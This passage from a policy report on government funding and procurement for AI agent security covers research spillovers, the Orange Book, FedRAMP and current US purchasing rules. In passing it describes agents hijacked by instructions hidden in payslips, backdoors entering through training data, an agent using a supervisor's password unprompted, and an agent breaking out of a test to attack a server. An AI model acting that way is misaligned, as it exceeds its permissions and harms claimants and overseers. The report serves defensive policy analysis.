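Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen made the best-known attempt to measure this for defence research in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first published as a working paper in 2019. Governments tend to fund industries that already look promising, so a simple comparison would credit public money with research that would have happened anyway. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and threats than on an industry's commercial prospects. They applied the method to industries in OECD countries and to individual French firms.

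In one study, a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry led companies to increase their own research there by an estimated 4.3% or so, which means public money attracted private money rather than replacing it. CSIS makes the same claim about AI, based mainly on historical evidence. Federal agencies paid for much of the early work on neural networks, and companies built on it decades later.

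The estimate is encouraging, but it can't be applied directly to agent security. The private money that each public dollar attracts is 0.43 times the ratio of private to public spending. Where companies spend twice as much as the government, that comes to 86 cents. For US AI as a whole, CSIS's figures of $109 billion in private investment and $3.3 billion in federal research give a ratio of 33, so the formula would give an implausible $14 for every public dollar. Much of the private investment isn't research, and the economists studied industries where public money was a far larger share of the total.

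One objection is that public money may only raise the pay of scarce researchers. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of any increase in US research spending goes into higher pay because the number of scientists grows slowly. He also argued that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30% to 50% too high. Higher pay also raises costs for companies that receive no public money, so they may do less research.

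Suppose 1,000 people in the world can do good research on agent security and each costs $400,000 a year, so the field spends $400 million. A government adds $40 million, and private spending stays the same. At the old rate of pay, the money would employ 100 more people. But if ε is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%, the workforce grows only by a factor of

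1.1^(ε/(1 + ε))

If ε is 0.5, the field gains about 32 researchers, and everyone's pay rises by about 6.6%. If ε is 2, it gains about 66.

Moretti and his colleagues also found that companies employed more researchers rather than just paying the same ones more. That result probably fits a mature industry better than agent security in 2026. Agent security needs people who understand both machine learning and practical computer security, and the Paris Peace Forum reports that well-resourced laboratories draw them away with higher pay and better computing. Funding may also produce results slowly because the science is immature. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) regards the closely related field of AI alignment as a science that still needs new discoveries, not an engineering problem that can be scaled up quickly.

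The fellowship is attractive because part of it trains people who would otherwise have gone into other fields, which raises ε. It costs about as much as the $40 million in the example. Spending on shared test facilities and computing time also avoids some of the competition for senior staff. Hiring 85 established researchers away from universities might add very little, even though it would look impressive.

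Private contributions to a public programme don't prove that the programme prompted them. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner commitments to the Genesis Mission. According to GovConWire, these include up to $50 million in access to IBM's quantum computers over five years. IBM might have offered researchers similar access anyway, to win future customers.

Cuts elsewhere can also offset new money. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reported that the administration has asked Congress for $4.0 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2027, down from about $8.8 billion. If Congress agreed and then set aside $30 million for agent security, universities could easily do less of this research than before, because much of it depends on ordinary NSF grants.

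### Whether outsiders can do the work

Public money mostly reaches universities, non-profits and small companies, which don't build the most capable models. Egan, Michaels and Withers write in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that private companies own almost 94% of US computing power, and that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of them. The Paris Peace Forum counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

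Much useful research requires only paid access to commercial models. The Princeton group measured reliability on such models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found and closed the gap between CaMeL-protected agents without training a model. Protections built around a model can also work with later models. Researchers can study training methods on openly downloadable models, although the results may not hold for stronger ones.

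Outsiders are much less able to study how agents behave inside developers' own systems. A university group could not have discovered what OpenAI's agents were doing in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and METR could investigate it only with OpenAI's cooperation. Outsiders also need developers' cooperation to investigate backdoors that enter through training data, because developers keep that data secret.

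Even when independent researchers pay for access, they depend on terms that the developer can withdraw, and the developer may not want its product to fail in public. Tests also cost more as agents improve, because measured capability keeps rising with the amount of computing an evaluator can buy. A group with a small budget will therefore underestimate what an agent can do. Government bodies also have trouble getting access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects US infrastructure, still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress.

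Kraprayoon proposes a research consortium led by DARPA and the NSF. Companies would contribute model access and computing credits. In return, they would get researchers working on their problems, early access to the results and full commercial rights to them. The government could use the results for its own purposes. The exchange looks fair for defences that companies want anyway, but less promising for research likely to show that a member's agent is unsafe, because that member could cooperate less. A consortium would need rules, agreed before the work starts, that protect researchers' access to the models and their right to publish.

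Egan and colleagues expect voluntary agreements like CAISI's to weaken as companies have more to lose from openness. They want the government to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case that happens. Such access would probably help research on what agents do during training more than another $30 million would. The same sum could do more for work on released agents, such as shared attack collections, independent tests and designs that limit the damage from hijacking, because researchers already have access to those models and mainly lack money and people.

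## Whether government purchasing changes what vendors build

Research can produce a better defence against hijacking, but vendors still have to build it into their products, even if their agents then complete fewer tasks. Governments can push them to add the defence by refusing to buy agents without it. The fourth premise is that vendors would respond by improving their products. They might instead ignore the requirement, or meet it only in a special edition for governments. US agencies have tried to improve security through purchasing requirements since the 1980s, with mixed results.

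### How one purchase can affect other customers

A vendor that wants a government contract supplies what the contract requires. Whether other customers benefit depends largely on what the vendor has to change. Training a model to resist hidden instructions costs about the same whether one office uses it or a million people do. Once a government contract has justified that expense, the vendor has little reason to keep a less resistant model for everyone else.

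Protections around the model, such as logs, filters and access controls, are easier to limit to government products than changes to the model itself. Anthropic sells a product called Claude for Government, and OpenAI's offer to agencies includes models in environments that have passed a federal security review. A vendor can add protections there without changing its ordinary product.

A government test can also produce a certificate that other buyers rely on. A bank that can't test agents itself might choose one that has passed, so the vendor could earn back what it spent on security that customers couldn't otherwise see.

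Other buyers may also adopt the government's contract terms. GSA has included its own AI terms in an agreement with OpenAI that state, local and tribal governments can use, so a small county gets terms it could hardly have negotiated alone. Some terms, such as incident reporting, affect the whole company because it can't watch for incidents on behalf of one customer only. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a reporting proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. Companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days.

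### When compliance pays

A vendor gains by meeting a requirement if

G + P > C + D

G is the margin (revenue minus the cost of serving the customer) on government sales that the vendor would otherwise lose. P is the margin on other customers that compliance wins or keeps. C is the cost of building the protection and passing the tests. D is what the vendor loses because compliance delays the product or makes it less useful to its customers.

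In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Even if OpenAI received the full $200 million in a single year, it would be about 0.5% of that revenue.

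If half of all revenue is margin, the contract is worth $100 million to OpenAI. Suppose the required protection costs $20 million and delays a new model, and that the company earns 5% less than it otherwise would until the model comes out. Each week of delay then costs about $19 million in margin. If no other customer cares about the protection, OpenAI would turn down the contract if it expected a delay of more than about four weeks.

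If the protection also raised OpenAI's other sales by 1% of its revenue, that would add $200 million in margin, twice the value of the Pentagon contract, and OpenAI would accept a delay of more than 14 weeks. But if the protected agent completed fewer tasks and OpenAI lost 1% of its revenue as a result, it would refuse the contract even with no delay. The reaction of private customers therefore matters more than the contract. The assumptions about margins and delays are invented, but that conclusion holds for any plausible values as long as the government's share of revenue is this small.

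The government's share of a vendor's business matters because a requirement that delays a product or makes it less capable affects sales to every customer. Leaving aside fixed costs and new customers, a vendor will accept a requirement that costs it 1% of its total margin only if the government provides more than 1% of that margin. A company that depends on government business will accept far more costly requirements.

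G includes only the sales a vendor would lose by refusing to meet the requirement. If half the agencies grant waivers, G falls by half, even though the written requirement is the same.

### What leverage remains when the product costs a dollar

The Pentagon contracts are not the government's only AI purchases. Since 2025, the GSA has negotiated government-wide prices under a programme called OneGov. GSA (2025) announced in August of that year that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each, and GSA announced later that month that Google would charge them $0.47. By late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page listed these offers:

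| Vendor | Price | Until | Open to state and local governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off usage charges | December 2028 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 40% off usage charges | January 2029 | Yes |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | No |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | No |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | No |

At $0.47 per agency, a vendor almost certainly loses money on every user, so it must expect some other gain, such as later sales at normal prices, staff who get used to its product, or a reputation that helps it sell elsewhere. These expected gains also belong in G, and in 2025 they were apparently large. GSA says its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion. That probably overstates what vendors gave up, because agencies would have bought much less at full price. Even so, vendors made large concessions to get access, and GSA took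 them mostly as lower prices. It could perhaps have paid a little more and asked each vendor to submit its agent to an independent hijacking test.

That opportunity may not last. Jessica Tillipman, who specialises in procurement law at George Washington University, argues that staff build their work around a product while it is cheap and then find it too disruptive to change. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her warning that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, also warns agencies about sellers that bid below cost to win a contract. Her argument seems right for an office that uses a single product, but it is weaker where an agency has several competing products available and its staff already know more than one.

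The newer OpenAI and Anthropic agreements have no minimum spend, so an agency can move its work elsewhere if it is dissatisfied with a vendor's security. But the vendor is not guaranteed any particular revenue for improving it.

Vendors' revenue from government may be growing, though. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that its 40% discount will save government $1 billion. If so, government buyers would pay about $1.5 billion over the discount's roughly 27 months, or nearly $700 million a year. That would be 1.7% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The estimate is the vendor's own, but Anthropic also reports that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year.

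A share of one or two per cent is enough to justify meeting inexpensive requirements, such as independent tests and incident reports, but not requirements that make the product noticeably worse for everyone else. Developers also don't always yield to a large buyer. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, at the risk of losing federal business, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

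### Developers and integrators

Many agencies hire an integrator instead of buying an agent directly from the company that trained the model. The integrator connects the model to the agency's records, sets its permissions and maintains the finished system. Some integrators work almost entirely for governments.

Suppose an integrator has $500 million in annual revenue, 80% of it from government, and a 10% profit margin. It would lose $40 million in profit a year by refusing a government-wide requirement. If compliance costs $5 million and drives away a tenth of its private business, it would lose only $6 million by complying. The integrator has far less money at stake than OpenAI, but a much stronger reason to comply.

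Integrators also control much of what limits the damage from a hijacked agent. They can deny the agent that reads payslips access to the payment system, require a clerk's approval for large transfers, and run the model inside a design such as CaMeL. They can also pass some pressure on to developers by choosing models that do better in attack tests.

An integrator cannot retrain the model or see how the developer trained it. The government isn't in a much better position. Tillipman (2026) points out that OpenAI retains control over the architecture and safety systems of the models it supplies to the Pentagon. In her view, the government's main failure is not securing adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through ordinary commercial channels. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, she calls governing AI through contracts flexible but "profoundly inadequate".

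The government therefore has the most influence over the part of an agent that private customers are least likely to use. Strict permissions for a benefits office protect its claimants but don't protect a bank that uses the same model in a different system.

OneGov moves the government towards direct deals with developers. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said in a webinar that agencies lose bargaining power when many resellers negotiate with them separately. This is a good reason to buy the model centrally. She also said that agencies still need outside firms for integration and cybersecurity. A central deal with OpenAI does not set security requirements for those firms' work.

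### The Orange Book

The most ambitious attempt to buy secure software began in the late 1970s, when the Pentagon wanted computers that could hold secret files while also serving people without clearance. It had been funding the development of such systems, but decided to publish criteria and evaluate commercial products against them. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which became known as the Orange Book, came out in 1983.

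The history of the Orange Book criteria comes mainly from Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's secure-development programme, so he knew both the government's side and the vendors'.

The Orange Book had seven classes, from D for minimal protection to A1 for a mathematically verified design. A C2 system had to control which users could open which files, record what they did, and prevent new files from exposing data from deleted ones. From B1 upwards, the system also had to label information by secrecy level and stop it from reaching people with lower clearance, even if its owner wanted to share it. Officials expected vendors to start at C2 and soon move up.

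By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed evaluation at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled the evaluation of its high-security system that year because the market was too small, and IBM stopped selling its B2 system and gave it to a consulting firm. Commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels, and even government customers bought few of the products. In a naval research experiment, a message system based on the same security model proved almost unusable.

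The government then set a lower target. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors completed 24 evaluations between 1984 and 1991, and 52 between 1992 and 1998. The busiest year was 1994, two years after the slogan's deadline, with 17. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and some of those covered new versions of the same product.

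Government purchasing led most vendors to submit their standard operating systems, the ones they sold to all customers, for C2 evaluation, so before long an agency could hardly buy one that had not been evaluated. The features that C2 required, such as access controls, are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Companies presumably had their own reasons to control who could open their files.

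However, when independent researchers began hunting for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, they found that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. Evaluators had spent much of their effort on documents. By the mid-1980s they wanted detailed design documents even for the C2 rating, and vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

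Vague wording also raised the cost of compliance. Evaluators and vendors argued for years about what counted as an "object" that needed access controls, in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. Vendors could not be sure what they would have to build.

When the requirement was clear, it did distinguish between products. IBM expected its RACF security software to reach C2, but in 1984 it received only C1, apparently because it did not stop deleted data from reappearing in new files. IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the system too much. ACF2, a competing product, did prevent it and got C2 at about the same time.

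Lipner concludes that the government was not a big enough market to fundamentally change how vendors built their products. The National Academies had called the Orange Book "only an interim stage" because of its shortcomings. The Orange Book's C2 rating did change which features vendors offered, except for any they would have offered anyway. But it did not make the products resist attack, and a larger government market alone would not have fixed that.

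### Common Criteria and FIPS 140

By the 1990s, European countries had evaluation schemes of their own, and a vendor that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999 governments agreed to replace these separate schemes with a shared one, the Common Criteria. When Lipner wrote, 17 countries carried out these evaluations and nine more accepted the results. This lowered a vendor's cost of compliance, C, and raised the government sales at stake, G.

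Mutual recognition made Common Criteria certificates more valuable to vendors but did not make them more informative for buyers. The first evaluations still relied heavily on design documents, and the member countries eventually concluded that those detailed examinations had produced no benefit. They moved to narrower descriptions of security features and specific tests of whether those features work. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

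FIPS 140, the US government's standard for encryption components, covers a much narrower subject. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* notes that a standard becomes important very quickly when the government both writes it and is one of the largest customers for products that meet it. Private companies also need the same encryption to protect payments and passwords. Encryption is unusually easy to test, because a tester can give a component a known input and check for the correct output. An agent that reads claimants' letters is much harder to test, because nobody can list every hostile letter in advance.

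Each of these certificates applies to one version of a product. That was already awkward for operating systems, and it is worse for agents because their models change so often. If each new model needs months of evaluation, an office must choose between a certified model and a newer one that may be harder to hijack.

### FedRAMP

Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has applied a common security review to cloud services, which run on a provider's computers instead of an agency's own. An independent assessor checks the service against a list of security controls, and an agency or board authorises it. Other agencies can then reuse the result instead of repeating the review.

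Reuse has been the programme's main success. The U.S. Congress found that 239 providers had authorisations by the end of fiscal 2021 and that agencies had reused them more than 2,700 times, or about 11 times per provider. *Cloud Security* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 24 large agencies increased the number of authorisations they used by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023.

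The programme also changed what vendors built, at least for government customers. Providers told GAO they had to update their infrastructure to meet the federal requirements. GAO examined use, cost and obstacles rather than breaches, so its review does not show how much safer the services became.

Estimates of the cost of an authorisation range from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because agencies and companies count different things. Suppose a small vendor pays $1 million for an authorisation and earns a margin of $50,000 from each agency that uses its service. If 11 agencies reuse the authorisation after the first customer, the vendor earns $600,000 and loses $400,000 overall. At $100,000 per agency, it earns $1.2 million and gains $200,000. A large vendor can spread the same cost over many more sales, so requiring authorisation can protect established companies from new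 competitors.

Uncertainty about the cost may discourage companies as much as the cost itself. A GAO official told Federal News Network that this uncertainty would probably scare companies away. Providers also had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them, received slow replies, and dealt with assessors who applied the rules inconsistently.

The programme then replaced the joint board that had authorised many services, when some providers were already partway through its process. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that this left those providers with indefinite uncertainty and continuing monitoring costs.

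Enforcement was also uneven. Nine agencies told GAO that they were using services without the authorisation OMB required. OMB was not adequately monitoring compliance. A vendor that saw competitors sell to agencies without an authorisation had less reason to pay for its own. The GSA's AI purchasing page also allows cloud providers that are still "in the process of obtaining authorization".

FedRAMP covers only part of the security problem for agents. It can help establish that a vendor protects its servers and controls who logs in, but an agent on a well-protected server can still follow instructions hidden in a payslip.

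### Software attestations

After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, President Biden ordered agencies in 2021 to demand more secure software. OMB memoranda of 2022 and 2023 put part of that order into effect. Agencies had to obtain a statement from each software producer about its own development practices, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the resulting form as an attempt to standardise how the government evaluated its suppliers.

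The requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when OMB director Russell Vought withdrew both memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of genuine investment in security. Each agency now sets its own policy, and may still use the form or ask for a list of a software product's components.

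Vought had a reasonable case against the form, because a vendor's signed statement about itself is weak evidence and no one tested the product by attacking it. But he cited no measurements, and he did not replace the form with anything that lets buyers compare products. Vendors may now also face a different request from every agency, which could cost them more than one standard form did.

Repeal also affects how vendors respond to the next requirement. Suppose compliance costs $12 million at the start and brings in $4 million in extra margin a year for five years. If the rule is sure to last, the vendor gains $8 million. If the rule is certain to last the first year but has a 30% chance of repeal each year after that, the expected margin is

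4 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴) ≈ $11.1 million

The vendor now expects to lose money by complying, even though the requirement hasn't changed. A company that put off complying with the attestation rule until the rule ended saved money, and its managers may well delay again.

A vendor loses less from repeal if its private customers want the same protection, because it keeps their business. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the materials developed under the old policy are still available to agencies, so the vendor's work may also keep some value with them.

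### Evidence from green buildings

We can't tell from these cases what vendors would have done without the government, because there was no comparable group of vendors that it left alone. The best evidence on that comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a points system run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. The policies did not apply to private developers.

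Simcoe and Toffel collected data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008 and compared 26 that had adopted such a policy with 180 that had not. They matched the cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of residents' environmental preferences. For each year a policy had been in force, a city had 2.1 more private LEED projects than its matched cities. That is about 30% of the average total of 7.4 private projects over the whole period.

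The effect on private construction is surprisingly large, with nearly four additional private projects for every government one. The same policies led to only 0.56 additional government projects a year. Some of these cities may have been heading towards greener construction anyway, in ways that population and Prius ownership don't capture. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the trend before and after adoption, the increase in the adopting cities was no longer statistically significant.

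The results for neighbouring cities are more convincing, because a city council's enthusiasm for green building can't easily explain what private developers did in the next town. Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 cities that had no policy, but bordered a city that did, with 291 matched cities. The neighbours had 0.15 more private projects for each year of the policy next door, or about 12% of their average total. This increase remained significant in the before-and-after analysis.

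The likely explanation is that developers hesitated to plan LEED buildings until local architects and contractors knew the standard, while architects and contractors hesitated to learn it until they had clients. A city that promised to build to the standard gave them a client. The number of accredited professionals in adopting cities rose by about 9 a year, or 22% of the average total, though that estimate is less certain. The policies were no more effective in cities with greener voters, so they probably did more than raise awareness of LEED.

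Agent security may have a similar deadlock. Few firms can attack an agent competently, and they won't hire more specialists until vendors want tests. Vendors won't pay for tests until buyers ask for the results, and buyers don't ask because hardly any results exist. A government that required an independent hijacking test for every agent it bought would give those firms steady work, and private buyers could then use them too.

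The comparison also has limits, which Simcoe and Toffel largely anticipated. Governments pay for about 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, far more than their share of a leading AI developer's revenue. Owners of LEED buildings can charge 3% to 5% more rent, but it isn't known whether customers would pay a similar premium for a certified agent. Most local policies used the same standard, while agencies that write their own tests could divide the market. The study shows that government purchasing can spread a certificate, but it counted LEED projects and didn't measure how much energy the buildings saved.

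Simcoe and Toffel also mention the risk that if a policy sets a sharp pass mark, suppliers that would otherwise have done better may aim just above it. A maximum attack success rate of 5% could similarly lead vendors of AI agents to aim just under 5%.

### Why some requirements worked better than others

C2 and the higher Orange Book classes are useful to compare because the same government set both in the same document. C2 spread because vendors could meet it in the product they sold to everyone. The higher classes required secrecy labels, which almost no private buyers wanted, so vendors had to recover the full cost of adding them from a few government sales.

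Resistance to hijacking in agents is closer to C2, since business customers want it too. But if they want it badly enough, vendors will supply it without government pressure, so government purchasing tends to work best when it is least necessary. A government contributes most when it tests for a quality that buyers already want but can't judge for themselves, and publishes the results.

Some protections mainly help people who aren't the vendor's customers. A claimant, for example, needs a record of why an agent refused her claim, but a private buyer may not care much about having one. The government would have to pay nearly the full cost of such protections itself, as it did with secrecy labels, and it will probably have more success getting them from integrators than from model developers.

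The Orange Book's successors also show that vendors build to pass the test, since they supplied documents when evaluators asked for them. If the list of hijacking attacks were fixed, vendors would train their models on that list, so the attacks have to change. But vendors also need requirements they can rely on, as the attestation rule and FedRAMP's mid-course reform show. An agency can meet both needs by keeping the requirement and the pass mark constant for several years while testers regularly replace the attacks.

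An office may have a good reason to seek a waiver for an agent that failed, for example if the only agent that passed can't work with the office's old benefits software. The waiver keeps pressure on the vendor if it names the missing protection and expires after six months. If the office can renew it without limit, the vendor can keep the sale without fixing anything.

The US government provides perhaps one or two per cent of a model developer's revenue, which is probably enough to persuade the developer to take part in such a test. The test costs little, and a good result helps the developer sell to everyone. Persuading the developer to build CaMeL into its standard product would be much harder, because the agent would then complete fewer tasks for every customer. The developer could instead offer CaMeL as a setting that only cautious offices switch on, which would leave most other customers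 without its protection.

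## What governments now require when they buy AI agents

No government-wide US rule yet requires a hijacking test before an agency can buy an AI agent. The current rules mainly protect the government's data, require agencies to test and supervise AI that affects people's rights, and discourage political bias in a model's answers.

| Rule | Who must comply | On reliability | On security | Other aims |
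|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies using AI | Testing, monitoring and human oversight for sensitive uses | No specific attack test | Faster adoption |
| OMB M-25-22 (April 2025) | Agencies buying AI | Contract terms that allow testing and monitoring | Data protection | Competition, American products |
| OMB M-26-04 (December 2025) | Agencies buying language models | Factual answers | None | Political neutrality |
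| GSA clause 552.239-7001 (September 2026) | Vendors under GSA contracts | Reasonable efforts at accuracy, record of steps | Data protection, incident notices | American-run systems |
| Defence act, sections 1512 and 1513 (December 2025) | The Pentagon and its AI suppliers | Testing and monitoring | Attacks on models, including planted instructions | None |

### The two memoranda of April 2025

The first memorandum, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) presented it as a way to remove barriers and improve public services. When the White House (2025) announced it, Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, complained that bureaucracy and outdated purchasing had slowed agencies' adoption of AI.

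Its strictest provisions concern "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as decisions on housing benefit. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor it, keep a trained person in charge and give people a way to appeal. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

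These are mostly reliability requirements. A realistic test should reveal that an agent reads monthly payslips as weekly ones, and if it doesn't, an appeal helps the claimant. But an agency could meet the testing requirement with a thorough accuracy test that includes no payslips with hidden instructions. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, and therefore much of the Pentagon's most sensitive use of AI.

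M-25-22 applies to purchases, starting with solicitations issued in October 2025. Agencies must prevent vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without consent. They must also plan for moving their data and work to another vendor, which would help with the loss of leverage that Tillipman expects at renewal. For high-impact systems, the contract must let the agency test and monitor the system as M-25-21 requires. The reliability requirements therefore apply to the vendor too, but they set no minimum score, so the agent that handles 90 of 100 claims correctly and the one that handles 75 could both qualify.

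### GSA's contract clause

GSA has since written some of these aims into a standard contract clause for language models. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA issued the clause on 28 September, to take effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "deviation" from its existing regulations, which let the agency use it before formal rulemaking.

The clause applies when the language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The welfare office's agent would meet both conditions if a federal agency bought it through GSA. A chatbot that a contractor uses to draft its own invoices would not.

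Most of the obligations concern data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the vendor must keep government data separate from other customers' data, not train models on it without permission, and delete it when the contract ends. If a security incident may have affected government data, the vendor must report it within 72 hours of discovering it, then give daily updates until it has dealt with the problem. The vendor must also give 30 days' notice of material changes to the model.

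A few provisions deal more directly with how an agent behaves. The vendor must provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and intervention. If the system works in several steps, the vendor must also give the agency access to a summary of the steps the system records. Officials can therefore reconstruct what an agent did to a claim, as far as the system recorded it, but the vendor doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

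If hidden text in a payslip makes the agent email a hundred applicants' files to an outsider, the vendor has to report the leak and may well have broken its duty to protect the data. So the clause gives vendors some reason to prevent hijackings that expose files. It gives them less reason to prevent hijackings that send a payment to the wrong account, because the data may never leave the system. If the agent uses a supervisor's password without being told to, the record of its steps may show this, but the clause doesn't require the vendor to restrict what the agent can access.

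For ordinary errors, the vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. An agent that flagged the payslips it could not read would be much more useful to a benefits office. But "reasonable efforts" applies to the vendor's conduct rather than the agent's results, so a vendor could try hard and still deliver an agent whose stated confidence is barely better than guessing at whether its answers are right.

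According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government has the right to run "automated assessments" of a model's safety, bias and truthfulness, and to suspend its use at any time. An agency with skilled testers could use the right to test to try attacking an agent before relying on it, but an agency that has none can sign the same contract and never test anything.

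The notice period could make such tests more practical. Gray Swan's hijacking competition lasted three weeks, so a tester who had everything ready could rerun attacks on a changed model within 30 days.

Integrators may find the clause hardest to satisfy. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that they can be responsible for meeting it without controlling the underlying model. They depend on the developer to tell them about changes and incidents, so they will need contracts that require it to. Those contracts put some of the government's pressure on developers that do not sell to it directly.

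### How the clause became narrower

The first public draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) went much further, covering AI capabilities in general rather than only language models that handle government data. It would also have overridden vendors' licence terms (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026) and banned AI components that foreign companies made or controlled.

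Vendors objected, and GSA dropped the ban in June. In the final clause, GSA instead asks them to maximise their use of systems developed and run in the United States, and to disclose any changes made to a model for a foreign government. GSA had also proposed different duties for companies along the supply chain, depending on their role. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) described four sets of duties, for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. In the final version, the duties apply only to subcontractors that handle government data.

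That makes sense for protecting data but less sense for protecting agents. Even if a developer never sees a claimant's file, the way it trains the model can determine how easily text hidden in that file hijacks the agent.

The clause also caps what a vendor pays toward removing the system if the government ends the contract because of the vendor's failure. The cap is 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. It doesn't cover every kind of damage, but it reduces one cost that might have made a vendor more careful.

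But the government's right to suspend a model became broader. The June draft allowed a suspension until the vendor had fixed its performance problems, while the final text allows one at any time. GSA thus kept wide discretion to stop using a model but required less of the vendor in advance. Suspension can limit the damage after an agent starts misbehaving, but it does little for the claimants whose payments have already gone to someone else.

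### The Pentagon's rules and two pending bills

Congress has been more specific about AI security in defence. Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must address attacks such as prompt injection (including agent hijacking), tampering with models, and corruption of their supply chain. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring.

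Section 1513, which covers suppliers, requires the Pentagon to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires and to build that framework into its contracting rules. The standards are partly meant to prevent spies from stealing a model's weights and saboteurs from corrupting its training data. These protections are especially important against backdoors that acceptance tests would miss, but a model that nobody has stolen or altered can still follow instructions hidden in a document.

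Neither section sets a maximum attack success rate. Congress told the Pentagon which threats to cover and left the department to decide how much protection is enough. That is reasonable for a law that has to outlast several generations of models, but the value of both sections depends on what officials write.

Two pending bills would add duties. S. 5601, the Banks–Gillibrand proposal on large Pentagon AI suppliers, would require reports of worrying model behaviour as well as thefts and vulnerabilities. GSA's clause requires incident notices only when government data is harmed, so an agent that broke out of a test and attacked a stranger's server might not have to be reported. Under S. 5601, it probably would. The other bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, concerns agents in civilian agencies' networks. Congress often adds such proposals to the annual defence bill, so either could become law without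 passing on its own.

### Political neutrality as a purchasing condition

President Trump's July 2025 order already makes political neutrality a condition of AI purchases across the government, through two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued in December, gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

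Truth-seeking overlaps with reliability because it means that a model should give factual answers and acknowledge what it doesn't know. Neutrality is a separate aim, which means that developers should not build partisan judgments into a model's answers. Whether an agent is neutral doesn't determine whether it will read a payslip or process a benefit claim correctly.

Officials turned a presidential order into new purchasing policies in less than eight months, so the government can impose a condition on AI products quickly when it wants to. Checking compliance has been harder. Hickok (2026) criticised the December memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. The software attestations that OMB abandoned in January 2026 also let vendors evaluate themselves.

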